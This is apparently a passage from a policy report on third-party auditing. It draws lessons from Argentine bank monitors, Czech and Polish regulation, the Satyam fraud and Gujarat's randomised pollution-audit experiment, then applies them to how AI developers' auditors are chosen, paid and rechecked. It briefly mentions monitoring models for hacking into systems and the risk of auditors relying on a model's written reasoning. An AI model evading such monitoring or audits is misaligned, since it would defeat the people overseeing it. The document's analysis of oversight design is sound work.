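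Auditors and brokers do not vote on cases, unlike the accountants on China's listing committee. But they have a more direct reason to please the firm they report on, because it usually chooses and pays them.

### Argentina's outside monitors

In 1991 Argentina fixed the peso at one US dollar and stopped its central bank from printing money freely. Inflation, which had reached almost 5,000% in 1989, soon fell to American levels. But with this limit the central bank could do little to rescue a failing bank, so supervisors needed to find weak banks early. They were badly prepared. According to Guidotti and Nicolini (2016), in *The Argentine banking crises of 1995 and 2001*, the central bank had diverted its supervisors in the 1980s to policing currency controls. It had to hire new staff, and two American bank supervisors helped it train the senior ones.

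Argentina's bank supervision was tested when Mexico devalued its currency in December 1994 and Argentine depositors panicked. By May 1995 they had withdrawn $8 billion, or 18% of all deposits. According to Calomiris and Powell's *Can Emerging Market Bank Regulators Establish Credible Discipline* (2001), the authorities liquidated 12 institutions during the year and another 39 merged. Powell was the central bank's chief economist when they wrote the study, so he was partly assessing his employer's work.

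Several researchers later showed that banks' own figures from before the crisis could predict which banks would fail and which would survive in over 90% of cases. Guessing that every bank would survive the year would have been right about three-quarters of the time. The figures did not help with banks that hid information. Some failures surprised supervisors, who only afterwards found undeclared offshore banks and off-balance-sheet contracts.

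The central bank decided to supplement its own inspections with private monitors. It drew up a list of firms that could audit banks and required each one to post a financial bond. In a dispute, an auditor could lose both the bond and its place on the list. The central bank also set minimum procedures for the audits and supervised the work.

Each bank also had to get a credit rating from an approved agency and, every year, borrow an amount equal to about 2% of its deposits from investors whom it would repay only after its depositors. These investors have a reason to want a cautious bank that shareholders may lack. Suppose a bank has assets worth 103 and owes 100 to depositors and 2 to the investors, which leaves 1 for shareholders. It considers a gamble with equal chances of gaining or losing 5.

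| Outcome | Depositors get | Investors get | Shareholders get |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gamble | 100 | 2 | 1 |
| Gamble succeeds | 100 | 2 | 6 |
| Gamble fails | 98 | 0 | 0 |
| Average with the gamble | 99 | 1 | 3 |

The gamble triples the shareholders' expected payoff and halves the investors'. Investors who look at a bank's books before lending should therefore avoid banks that take such gambles, or charge them more interest. A supervisor who can't judge the gamble can still see that a bank has trouble borrowing.

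The central bank also published data on almost every loan above $50, so anyone could look up a borrower on its website and see what they owed to each bank and whether they were paying. An outsider could notice if one bank classed a borrower as sound while another reported the same person in arrears.

Some of this was meant to put pressure on supervisors. Argentine law gave them little protection if a bank sued and little scope to act against a bank that still formally met the rules. If a bank had failed for years to find a willing lender and then collapsed, its supervisors could not claim to have had no warning.

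### How well the monitors worked

Depositors did respond to risk. Calomiris and Powell used 1,138 quarterly observations of private commercial banks between 1993 and early 1999. If a bank charged its borrowers 10 percentage points more than another bank did, which usually means its borrowers are riskier, its deposits grew about 2.5 points more slowly that quarter. Riskier banks also had to pay depositors higher interest. But the share of loans that borrowers had stopped repaying, which seems the most obvious warning sign, had no consistent effect.

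The borrowing rule separated strong banks from weak ones. Among banks that complied fully or were exempt, 14% of loans were going unpaid in 1996–99, compared with 25% among banks that complied weakly or not at all. But the gap was nearly as wide in 1993–94, years before the rule, at 13% and 23%. The rule therefore seems to have identified weak banks well, but this comparison provides no evidence that it made them safer.

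The rule was also hard to enforce. It took effect in January 1998, just after the Asian financial crisis had made borrowing difficult for everyone. The central bank postponed the deadline several times, accepted more kinds of debt and changed the penalties. Some banks complied by taking a two-year deposit from another Argentine institution, possibly as a favour. The central bank also kept secret which banks had complied, fearing that the public would misread the list. Calomiris and Powell point out that this secrecy fits poorly with a policy of trusting the market's judgement.

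The central bank at first approved eight rating agencies, and some seemed to give higher ratings than others. A bank that can pick its own agency has a reason to pick a generous one. Standard guidelines didn't solve this, so the central bank cut the list to four international agencies. At the end of 1998, 89 of the 103 rated banks were investment grade, meaning the agency thought them fairly unlikely to default.

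Some of the agencies' ratings were poor. When Calomiris and Powell presented their work, the economist Eric Rosengren pointed out that two of three failed banks had investment-grade ratings, as did four of five others that the authorities had to deal with. Eight banks are too few to measure an agency's accuracy, but Powell accepted that the central bank's own ratings had done better than the agencies'. He also said that some highly rated banks had failed because of fraud. On this evidence, the small public staff judged banks better than the private firms they had brought in.

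Calomiris and Powell don't test whether the bonded auditors did better work than auditors had done before.

### The risk that every bank shared

In 1998 the World Bank ranked Argentina's bank regulation tied for second with Hong Kong's among 12 developing economies, behind Singapore's. Three years later the banking system collapsed. Between March and October 2001 depositors withdrew about 18% of their money, and in December the government restricted withdrawals. It then defaulted on its debt, abandoned the fixed exchange rate and converted dollar contracts into pesos.

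Guidotti and Nicolini report that in 2000 the banks held 32% more capital than the rules required, and the rules already required more than international standards did. But well over half of the banks' loans were in dollars, and many of the borrowers earned pesos. If the peso lost half its value, a shopkeeper who owed $10,000 would still take in the same number of pesos, but the debt would double from 10,000 pesos to 20,000. The rules made no allowance for this risk. Guidotti and Nicolini consider that their most important weakness, though they admit that limiting dollar loans would have slowed the growth of mortgages.

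An auditor checking one bank at a time could easily have missed the danger that borrowers would be unable to repay their dollar loans after a devaluation. At the conference where Calomiris and Powell presented, Powell answered a related question about the two currencies by saying that the banks' peso and dollar books were fairly well matched. On paper, the dollars a bank owed its depositors were largely offset by the dollars its borrowers owed it, but this protected the bank only if those borrowers could still pay.

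Private experts with money at stake didn't do much better. In March 2000 Goldman Sachs calculated that the peso was overvalued by only 7.6% and recommended that its clients buy it.

It would be unfair to blame the monitors for the crisis. Guidotti and Nicolini think that no banking system, however strong, can survive a complete economic collapse, and depositors still distinguished between banks to some extent. Almost half of the deposits withdrawn between March and October came from the two largest public banks, which were the most exposed to the government's troubles. But more auditors of the same kind would not have helped, because they would have taken the exchange rate for granted like everyone else. Auditors of AI models could make a similar mistake if they all relied on, for example, a model's written reasoning to show what it was doing.

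### Brokers in Warsaw and Prague

Private monitors are of limited use if nobody acts on their reports. Some economists think markets can solve this problem with little regulation. A company that wants investors' money can hire a respected firm to certify its accounts, and can sign a contract promising to treat shareholders fairly. Investors can sue if the company breaks that promise. This depends on judges being willing to work through complicated contracts, and in many countries they aren't.

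*Coase Versus the Coasians* (Glaeser, Johnson and Shleifer, 2001) presents a simple model in which an official must decide whether a suspect, such as a broker accused of manipulating prices, broke the rules. The official can let every suspect go, punish every suspect, or investigate and get the answer right. Officials value a just result, but investigating takes effort. Some also gain from punishing people, because their budget or promotion depends on it.

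Suppose that one suspect in four is guilty, and that the official values a just result at 10 and the effort of an investigation at −3. The table shows the average value of each choice to the official, depending on how much the official gains from each punishment.

| Gain from each punishment | Let everyone go | Punish everyone | Investigate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **7.5** | 2.5 | 7 |
| 4 | 7.5 | 6.5 | **8** |
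| 10 | 7.5 | **12.5** | 9.5 |

An official with nothing to gain, such as an independent judge, lets everyone go. A moderate gain makes investigating worthwhile, and a large one leads the official to punish innocent people without investigating. If companies and brokers must disclose enough to cut the cost of investigating from 3 to 1, investigating is worth 9 even to the judge, who starts doing it. Good disclosure therefore partly makes up for weak motivation and makes an eager regulator less likely to punish people carelessly.

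Poland and the Czech Republic took opposite approaches to securities regulation in the 1990s. Poland required extensive disclosure from companies issuing shares and from brokers and other intermediaries, and it set up an independent commission with strong incentives to enforce the rules. The Czech government, whose leaders admired free-market economics, had lax rules and left enforcement to a poorly motivated office in the finance ministry.

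The two countries were otherwise much alike at the start. Both had left communism in 1989 and reformed quickly. The European Bank for Reconstruction and Development gave them nearly identical marks for most reforms, and in a 1996 business survey on the fair administration of justice, the Czech Republic scored 2.93 out of 6 and Poland 2.92. Polish company law protected small shareholders slightly better, scoring 3 out of 6 on a standard index against 2 for Czech law. Glaeser and colleagues don't think this difference explains what followed.

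Polish companies were soon raising $1 billion a year by selling new shares, while Czech companies raised nothing, according to Euromoney's *Why Poland wins*. Many Czech companies left the stock exchange, and insiders took so much from shareholders that the practice got its own name, "tunneling". *Coase v. the Coasians* (Johnson and Shleifer 1999), an earlier version of the study, described this as a near collapse of the market. The Czech government began to tighten its rules in 1996. Hungary regulated more than the Czechs and less than the Poles, and its market was in between.

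This compares only two countries, with a third as a rough check, and the two differed in more than their regulation. The Czech government had privatised faster, by giving citizens vouchers for shares, and so put many more companies on the market at the start. Some of these would probably have left the exchange under any regulator. Poland's economy was also 10% larger in 1997 than in 1989, while the Czech economy was 10% smaller, and growing companies have more reason to sell shares. Poland introduced its commission and its disclosure rules together, so the comparison can't show how much either would have done alone, but it fits the model's prediction that the two support each other.

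### Satyam's bank balances

Satyam, an Indian software company, collapsed in January 2009 after a fraud of about 78 billion rupees. Like other listed companies, it had paid its own auditor, a firm in the Price Waterhouse network.

Satyam's invented figures included money in the bank, which is about the easiest thing in a company's accounts to check, because the auditor can write to the bank and ask for the balance. SEBI, the securities regulator, found that Price Waterhouse hadn't obtained this confirmation for Satyam's bank balances and fixed deposits, and had missed fake invoices. SEBI inferred gross negligence, according to Finsec Law Advisors' *SAT overturns SEBI order against Price Waterhouse*.

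A regulator with no accountants could have sent the same letter if it had the legal power to make the bank answer. It couldn't have written to every bank about every listed company, but a few dozen letters a year about randomly chosen companies would have cost very little and given every auditor a reason to expect a letter about one of its clients.

SEBI took until January 2018 to punish the auditor, when it barred Price Waterhouse from auditing listed companies for two years and ordered it to hand over 131 million rupees plus 12% annual interest since January 2009, as The Hindu reported. SEBI's *Order in respect of M/s Price Waterhouse, Bangalore* (2018) covers two partners and 11 firms in seven cities. A ban on only one office might have achieved little, because a sister firm could have taken over its clients.

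In September 2019 an appeal tribunal quashed SEBI's ban on the PricewaterhouseCoopers firms, calling it punitive rather than preventive. It ruled that only the accountants' own professional institute could judge whether an auditor had met auditing standards, and that negligence didn't prove fraud. Bar and Bench's *SAT sets aside SEBI order barring PricewaterhouseCoopers firms* reports that the tribunal relied partly on a statement by Satyam's chairman that the auditors had been kept in the dark. That may have been true, but an auditor's job includes finding what a chairman tries to hide.

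The tribunal partly upheld the recovery of the fee, according to NDTV's *Tribunal quashes 2 year Sebi ban on PwC in Satyam scam*. The Supreme Court then suspended the tribunal's finding that SEBI had no power to ban auditors, according to Modak's *PwC-Satyam case*. Suspending the finding during the appeal didn't settle the question, so more than ten years after the fraud came out, SEBI still couldn't be sure it was allowed to ban the auditor.

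Taking back the fee is a weak deterrent. Suppose an auditor charges 10 for an audit that costs 8 to do properly and 3 to do carelessly. A careful audit earns 2 and a careless one earns 7. If the only penalty is returning the fee, the careless audit is more profitable unless the auditor expects to be caught more than half the time. If the auditor would also lose a bond of 40, as it might under a scheme like Argentina's, the careful audit is more profitable once the chance of being caught is above 10%. Auditors also risk their reputations and lawsuits from investors, so their real incentives to be careful are stronger than in this example. But Satyam's auditor faced the same risks and still didn't get the confirmations.

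### What the cases support

Outside monitors were fairly good at identifying visibly weak banks. They did much worse when a firm lied to them, as Satyam did, or when everyone shared a mistaken belief, as in Argentina. A regulator that relies on them therefore needs other ways to detect deception and shared mistakes.

A regulator can sometimes catch a firm's lies more easily by asking someone else. An AI authority could ask a cloud company how much computing power a developer had rented, and compare the answer with what the developer told its auditor. This takes no knowledge of machine learning. The check wouldn't work for a developer that runs its own data centres. The cloud company may also be one of the developer's investors, so the authority would want the right to see the bills.

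The law also needs to specify, before the first scandal, who can punish an auditor and for what. Argentina's central bank could remove an auditor from its own list, whereas SEBI had to argue about its powers after a scandal, against a large firm with good lawyers and strong reasons to appeal.

These cases can't show how often audits fail. People study Satyam because it collapsed, and they rarely write about the thousands of companies with no known fraud. Some of those companies' audits were careful, some were careless but had nothing to find, and a few probably missed frauds that are still hidden. To learn the failure rate, a regulator has to recheck a random sample of audits, including those that nobody has complained about. Some countries have set up bodies to inspect auditors' work, and researchers in the Indian state of Gujarat rechecked pollution auditors' measurements in a controlled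 experiment.

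## Who chooses, pays and rechecks the auditor

A regulator can give auditors less reason to please the firms they check by choosing the auditor, setting a fixed fee, and sending someone else to repeat some of the work. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment that tested these changes together on pollution audits in Gujarat, India.

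### Audits that cost less than the measurements

The Gujarat Pollution Control Board oversees about 20,000 plants and lacks the staff to inspect them all. In 1995 farmers went to court over industrial waste in an irrigation canal, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief from a non-profit that helped fund the experiment. In response, the Gujarat High Court ordered the plants most likely to pollute to get a yearly audit from private auditors, on top of the board's own inspections.

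An audit team spent about a day at each plant in each of three seasons, measured the pollution in its wastewater and chimney gases, and sent a report to the plant and the board. On paper the safeguards were strict. A team needed four qualified members and could audit at most 15 plants a year, and an audit firm couldn't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. The board could take away the licence of an auditor who filed a false report and close a plant that filed no report.

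But the plant chose and paid the auditor, and hardly anyone checked the auditor's figures. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees (about $200). The plants that disclosed a price had paid about 24,000 rupees on average. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, would have cost about 40,000, so some auditors can't have taken all the measurements they reported.

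Plants, auditors and the board all agreed that the reports were unreliable, so the board barely used them. Industry then asked the High Court to abolish the audits because the board wasn't following them up, but the court refused.

### The two-year experiment

The researchers studied all 473 plants that had to use this kind of auditor in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They randomly assigned 233 to a new system for the 2009 and 2010 audits and left the other 240 under the old one.

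| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Fee for each audit | Whatever the two agree, about 24,000 rupees on average | 45,000 rupees, from a central pool |
| Chance of a backcheck | None that auditors knew of | 20% |
| Pay for accuracy | None | From the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees in place of the flat fee |

In a backcheck, someone else repeats an auditor's measurement unannounced. Here engineering colleges measured the same pollutants at the same spots, usually within two weeks of the auditor. The colleges were licensed to audit only a more polluting class of plants, so they never competed for this work.

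In the second year, the researchers scored each auditor by how far its readings differed from the backchecks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees an audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000. Near the end of that year, they sent the colleges on unannounced visits to a sample of plants under the old system. Those visits didn't affect anyone's pay, and the board never saw the results.

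### False reports under each system

The pattern was clearest for dust from boiler chimneys, which the law capped at 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the limit and that 73% were between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself. The colleges found 59% of the plants over the limit and 19% in that band. They also found more very clean plants than the auditors had. An auditor who invents a reading cannot know that a plant is unusually clean, and a figure just under the limit attracts little attention.

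The table shows the share of all readings, air and water combined, that were within the legal limit. The percentages are approximate because they are sums of the study's regression estimates.

| | Auditors' reports | Backchecks | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old system | 85% | 56% | 29 points |
| New system | 67% | 62% | 5 points |

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as compliant. The new system cut such reports by about 80%, but its auditors still put 39% of dust readings in the narrow band below the limit, where the colleges found 14%.

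Some of the difference may come from plants turning on their filters for the auditor's visit, since they knew the dates. But plants under both systems knew the dates, so this can't explain why the difference shrank.

### The same auditors in both groups

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. Comparing each firm's reports under the two systems tests whether the new one, which paid better, simply attracted better auditors. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new system, compared with 15 points across all firms.

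The improvement therefore didn't come from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones. Nor did it come from the extra income or from firms knowing that researchers were watching, because either would have changed a firm's work in both groups. A stricter comparison of each firm's readings with the backchecks supports the same conclusion, but it uses far fewer readings and its result could be due to chance.

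These firms evidently knew how to measure pollution. This is encouraging for a regulator with few experts, because the board got much better information without training the auditors, and other people did the rechecking.

### Why the plants polluted less

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at the plants. It was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system, where a standard deviation reflects how widely readings vary between plants. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by J-PAL, the research network behind the experiment, puts the reduction at 28%. The comparison excludes plants in the team's separate trial of extra government inspections, which ran at the same time.

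Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to tell from chance. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of the fall. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1% of readings, the estimate dropped to 0.11. They think the extreme readings were genuine, because those plants had records of breaking the rules.

The share of readings within the limit hardly rose, because nearly all the cleaning up happened at the worst plants. This fits how the board punished plants. It threatened to close a plant or cut off its power in under 10% of cases where the plant exceeded a limit by less than half, but in more than 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit. In the year before the study, it had cut off the utilities of about a tenth of the plants. Owners of very dirty plants therefore had good reason to fear an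 accurate report. Better audits would probably have changed little if the board had never punished anyone.

Duflo and colleagues estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant, including what plants spent on cleaning up, and brought benefits of about $7,300. They call these numbers far from definitive.

### Four changes at once

Every plant in the new system got all the changes, so comparing plants can't show the effect of any one change alone. Testing each change separately would have meant splitting the 473 plants into groups too small to give meaningful results.

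Bonuses for accuracy started only in the second year. At that point, auditors under the new system began reporting more pollution, by about a quarter of a standard deviation, while reports under the old system stayed flat. This suggests that the bonuses helped, but anything else that changed for those auditors at the start of 2010 could explain the increase. Tentative evidence also suggests that auditors under the old system became more accurate after a surprise backcheck at one of their clients.

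Duflo and colleagues also argue that the changes depend on each other. An auditor who gets a higher fee but expects no checks can keep the money or pass some of it back to the plant. If the plant still hires the auditor, a reputation for leniency brings in work even when the auditor expects checks. Random assignment removes the value of that reputation, but an auditor whose fee doesn't cover the cost of measuring will still be tempted to invent the readings.

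### When a false report doesn't pay

Suppose an auditor gains g from a false report, has a probability q of being caught, and loses L if caught. The auditor then gains g − q × L on average, which is a loss if q × L is greater than g.

Suppose the board had kept Gujarat's old system and only added backchecks, so that q is 0.2, and that a plant would refuse to hire an auditor who told the truth. A false report then gains the auditor the whole average fee of about 24,000 rupees, so L has to exceed 24,000 / 0.2 = 120,000 rupees, or five audits' fees. A team that audits the maximum of 15 plants earns 360,000 rupees a year, so losing its licence for one year would cost it three times the required 120,000 rupees.

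Without backchecks the threat is much weaker. If the board had a 1% chance of catching a false report, L would have to exceed 2.4 million rupees, or 100 audit fees, to deter the auditor. The old rules allowed the board to take away an auditor's licence, but auditors had little reason to expect it.

This calculation makes several simplifications, and most of them make the licence look like a stronger threat than it is:

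- **Fees are not profit.** Under the new system an honest audit of a textile plant brought in 45,000 rupees and cost about 40,000, so a team with 15 of them would make only about 75,000 rupees a year. An auditor who made up the readings would save about 26,000 rupees in travel and laboratory costs on each audit. L would then have to exceed 130,000 rupees, which is almost two years of honest profit.
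- **A mismatch isn't proof.** Pollution varies from day to day, so an honest reading can differ from a backcheck ten days later. If the board could prove only half of the false reports it checked, q would fall to 0.1 and the required loss would double. This would be a bigger problem with AI evaluations, where results depend more on the tester's skill.
- **Auditors may cheat everywhere.** A team that falsified all 15 reports would face a backcheck on at least one of them with a probability of about 96%. But it would also gain 15 fees, so L would have to exceed about 373,000 rupees, slightly more than a year's income.

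The first point may help explain why the bonuses seemed to work. A team that did 15 audits and ranked in the least accurate quarter would earn 262,500 rupees less than if it had ranked in the top half. That is more than three times the yearly profit an honest team would lose if its licence were taken away.

Each reform changes one term of the condition. Random assignment and a central pool reduce g, because a lenient auditor no longer wins clients. Backchecks raise q, and bonuses raise L. Because q is multiplied by L, a heavy penalty has no effect if nobody checks. Duflo and colleagues cite Di Tella and Schargrodsky's study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, in which higher wages reduced corruption only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high.

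### What lasted in Gujarat

The board's leaders approved the reform in 2012, but a court order had established the audits, so the High Court had to agree to any change, which took until January 2015. According to J-PAL, software has assigned auditors to plants at random across the state since March 2015, so neither the board's officials nor the auditors can influence the match. Plants pay a fixed price.

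The backchecks did not last. After the 2015 reform, 3ie reported that the board would have auditors' work double-checked, but in its 2019 brief it found that officials were only reading the audit reports. A former official told 3ie that "only a few of the suggestions which were practicable were taken up". 3ie suggests that the board may have lacked money or staff, or that existing auditors may have resisted.

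Gujarat therefore kept the changes that reduce g and dropped the one that raises q. A plant can no longer choose a lenient auditor, but an auditor can still save money by not measuring, or take a payment from the plant once the software has matched them. The experiment tested the whole package, so we can't infer from its results how accurate the audits have been since 2015.

India's state auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG), examined a small sample of 26 audit reports from 2017–18 and 2018–19 in *Other important issues*, a chapter of its 2022 report on air pollution in Gujarat. The audit reports covered plants such as refineries, power stations and textile mills. Their figures for chimney emissions didn't match those from the board's own inspections or from the continuous monitors that some plants have. Only six reports calculated a plant's total emissions, and five of those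 did it wrongly. All the noise measurements were taken in the daytime, though the limits are different at night. The board hadn't raised the missing emissions figures or the noise tests with the plants' auditors.

The readings may come from different days, so the mismatches don't prove that anyone lied. A backcheck soon after each audit is a way to find out whether someone did. The public couldn't investigate the mismatches because the board didn't publish the reports.

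In February 2018 the state also abolished 223 of the board's 728 posts. Between 2007–08 and 2019–20 the number of permits the board had granted under the main pollution laws more than tripled, from 9,251 to 30,964, while the number of samples it analysed rose by only a quarter, so samples per permit fell from about two to less than one. Such a board has the most to gain from backchecks, because outsiders can do them, but is also the least likely to be able to fund them.

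### Standing inspectors of auditors

Backchecks are easier to keep going if checking auditors is someone's permanent job. In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 set up a private non-profit corporation, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, to oversee the auditors of listed companies. The board decides who may do these audits, and it investigates and fines auditors.

This raises q and L but does little about g, because a listed company still chooses and pays its auditor. Three former chairmen of the SEC, the American securities regulator, wanted companies to have to change auditors regularly, but the act didn't require it. Duflo and colleagues discussed the act in 2013 and wrote that they knew of no reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors.

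In 2008, American credit rating agencies made a small change to how they were paid, agreeing with New York's attorney general to collect their fees upfront. An agency that has already been paid loses less by giving a low rating, though it may still lose the next job.

Inspecting an auditor's paperwork and repeating the measurement also catch different faults. In the Satyam fraud, an inspector reading the auditor's file could have noticed that the bank's confirmation was missing. An inspector reading a file from Gujarat would have seen a complete set of plausible readings just below the limit. Many such files together would look suspicious, but only someone who repeated the measurements at the chimney could tell which ones were false.

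Random assignment fits some audits better than others. Duflo and colleagues note that a financial auditor needs time to learn a client's books, so a regulator might do better to assign one for several years. But a plant or company gains more from winning over an auditor who stays longer, which makes backchecks more important.

### Whether other regulators copied it

Officials in other Indian states heard about the results early, and Andhra Pradesh's pollution board sent delegates to Gujarat. That board and Odisha's consulted widely on their own versions, but neither had changed anything by 2019. Firms in both states only had to certify their own compliance once a year. Unlike Gujarat, these states had no court order behind them and no existing private auditors, so they would have had to set up an audit system like Gujarat's old one before they could reform it. National bodies, including the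 government's think tank NITI Aayog, praised the Gujarat model, and the US Environmental Protection Agency cited the experiment in its guidance.

In August 2025 India's national government went further by issuing the Environment Audit Rules (Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change, 2025), which cover projects and industries across the country. The rules require random assignment of auditors and bar auditors from checking firms in which they have a financial interest. A designated agency will license, monitor and discipline auditors, making it the kind of standing inspector that Gujarat lacks. In June 2026 the environment minister, Bhupender Yadav, said the process and rules for the audits were in place, according to *Third-Party Audits Mandated to Curb Illegal Mining* (2026).

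The rules leave open much of what made the experiment work. They don't specify the audit fee, which the government will set in guidelines, so it could again end up below the cost of measuring. The agency must monitor auditors, but the list of its duties doesn't specify how, or what share of audits it should recheck. If an auditor's report conflicts with a government official's, the official's is final. This is sensible when the official is careful, but it lets an official who is close to the firm overrule an honest auditor. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* argues that unclear authority and a lack of transparency could damage the auditors' credibility.

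Another provision might bring back the old conflict of interest. The rules list audits done "upon assignment by the project proponent", meaning the company itself, as part of an auditor's normal work. If companies can still commission some of their own audits, a reputation for leniency will again help an auditor win business, and an auditor randomly assigned to a paying client may be reluctant to report honestly for fear of losing that client.

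## How the auditors of AI developers are appointed, paid and checked

Six AI companies have promised, in a voluntary accord with the White House, to hire outside auditors by the end of December 2026 to check the safety of their models. California has passed two laws about who may do such work. Under the accord and both laws, the developer still chooses and pays its own auditor, as the plants in Gujarat did before the reform.

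### The White House accord

President Trump signed the accord on 29 September with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceX and the chipmaker Nvidia. It has four layers, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Company staff run controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour, including whether it hacks into systems it shouldn't. A separate internal team and an independent external auditor or evaluator each check that the controls work. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

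The dates came on 3 December, after the companies met the administration's AI task force. Each company agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December. It also committed to have minimum internal standards for its controls by 31 January 2027, and "will aim to" have the board committee meet by then, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. But as Stan points out, there is no deadline for the auditor to finish, so a company could keep its promise by signing a contract on 30 December for work that starts the following summer.

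Oddly, a company may also hire its auditor a month before it has any standards to audit against, and the company will write those standards itself. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objects that the companies are free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

Avani Desai, who runs Schellman, a firm that sells AI audits, writes in *Schellman CEO* (2026) that the accord doesn't define who may do the audits, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality, and one might hire the firm that designed its controls to audit them. Schellman would gain from stricter rules on who qualifies, but the criticism still seems right.

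Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves. According to *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026), no public authority receives the reports or can impose sanctions. The accord is weaker here than Gujarat's old system, in which the pollution board got a copy of every report. Independent directors may take a bad report seriously, since a scandal would hurt the company they oversee. But their duty is to the company, and a regulator in another country has no way to learn what they read.

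### California's two laws

Governor Gavin Newsom signed both of California's audit laws on 9 September 2026. SB 813 sets up a scheme for officially recognising "independent verification organisations". The scheme is voluntary and the law takes effect on 1 January, according to a press release from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

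The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write the application requirements for these organisations, the criteria for choosing them and the procedure for suspending them. It sets no date for approving the first one. Shortly before the signing, Stan had reported a stricter requirement, that the state certify the organisations by 1 January 2028.

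A verification organisation may charge the company it assesses "reasonable market rates", but the payment can't depend on the result. An organisation that reports problems can still lose the next contract. Each year it must report to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on changes in its funding that affect its independence, but it doesn't have to report what it found in any company's model.

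No developer has to hire one of these organisations. One reason to do so is that a court hearing a lawsuit over harm from a model can treat an audit to a recognised standard as relevant but not conclusive evidence. Developers that expect lawsuits therefore have a modest incentive to choose a good auditor, because they would want one whom a judge will believe.

An earlier version of SB 813 would have created a state commission to write standards for assessing the AI systems themselves, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. One tier of standards would have covered compliance with the law, and a more demanding tier would have reflected the best current practice. In the signed version, the agency focuses mainly on who qualifies as an auditor, so an approved organisation may still have no official standard to apply.

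The other law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, only registered auditors may sell or carry out audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The accord isn't state law, so auditors hired under it could probably work without registering unless they also check compliance with California's rules.

A registered auditor must give the client a report that covers the audit's limits, including any evidence or access the auditor lacked, and must keep the supporting documents for ten years. These records would help anyone rechecking the work later, but the law doesn't provide for routine rechecks. The agency may investigate when someone reports misconduct, and can remove the auditor from the register after giving it a chance to respond.

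A client who got a lenient report has no reason to complain, and outsiders don't see the report. Complaints are most likely to come from the auditor's employees, whom the law protects from retaliation.

Legislators also weakened the rule on job moves. An earlier draft barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final law only bars them from seeking or accepting such a job while they are working on the audit, so they can apply as soon as it ends. The law is stricter about moves in the other direction, because an audit firm can't assign someone who worked on the same subject for the client in the past 12 months.

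California's law treats accountants separately. Those who follow their profession's own standards count as meeting the law's rules on independence, and the state's accountancy board investigates complaints against them. This settles in advance who can punish an auditor, a question that SEBI, India's securities regulator, had to fight over in court after the Satyam fraud.

The register could be expensive to run. Officials estimated that an earlier version would cost $5–10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025). If 20 auditors registered and their fees had to cover $5 million, each would pay $250,000 a year, not far below the price of a basic audit. Small specialist groups would probably drop out, so the state may have to cover much of the cost itself.

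Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told CIO Dive that the two laws are a first step towards a system in which more audits are required or expected. Companies will have worked with their accord auditors for up to a year before California has to publish its criteria, and for two years before the register opens.

### Washington and Brussels

CIO Dive reports that OpenAI would prefer a federal requirement for independent assessments, and the company has published a blueprint for a federal law that includes third-party audits. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objects that the blueprint's duties have to be carried out in sequence, and that audits come late because they rely on steps the blueprint doesn't state. This is a fair objection to most audit proposals. An official can't license an auditor without defining competence, which requires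 some agreement on what the auditor should measure. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what their designers intend.

The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft dated 2 June (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would require a licensed auditor, which neither Californian law does. The small federal testing centre would have to judge the auditors' competence.

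Under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, the Commission can appoint the evaluators itself, and the developer has no say in who they are. But the Commission decides when to use this power, so a model may reach the market and go out of date without such an evaluation.

The table compares these arrangements with the two systems in Gujarat. It leaves out the House draft, because a draft can change as much as SB 813 did.

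| Arrangement | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Who gets the full report | Who rechecks the work | Who can strike the auditor off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The plant | The plant | The plant and the pollution board | Nobody | The board |
| Gujarat, new system | Researchers, at random | A central pool | The plant and the board | Engineering colleges, for 20% of audits | The board |
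| White House accord | The company | The company | A committee of the company's board | Nobody | Nobody |
| SB 813 | The company, if it wants an audit | The company | The company | Nobody routinely | The state agency |
| AB 1405 | The company | The company | The company | Nobody, unless someone complains | The state agency; accountants answer to their own board |
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | The Commission | Presumably the Commission | The Commission | Nobody routinely | The Commission |

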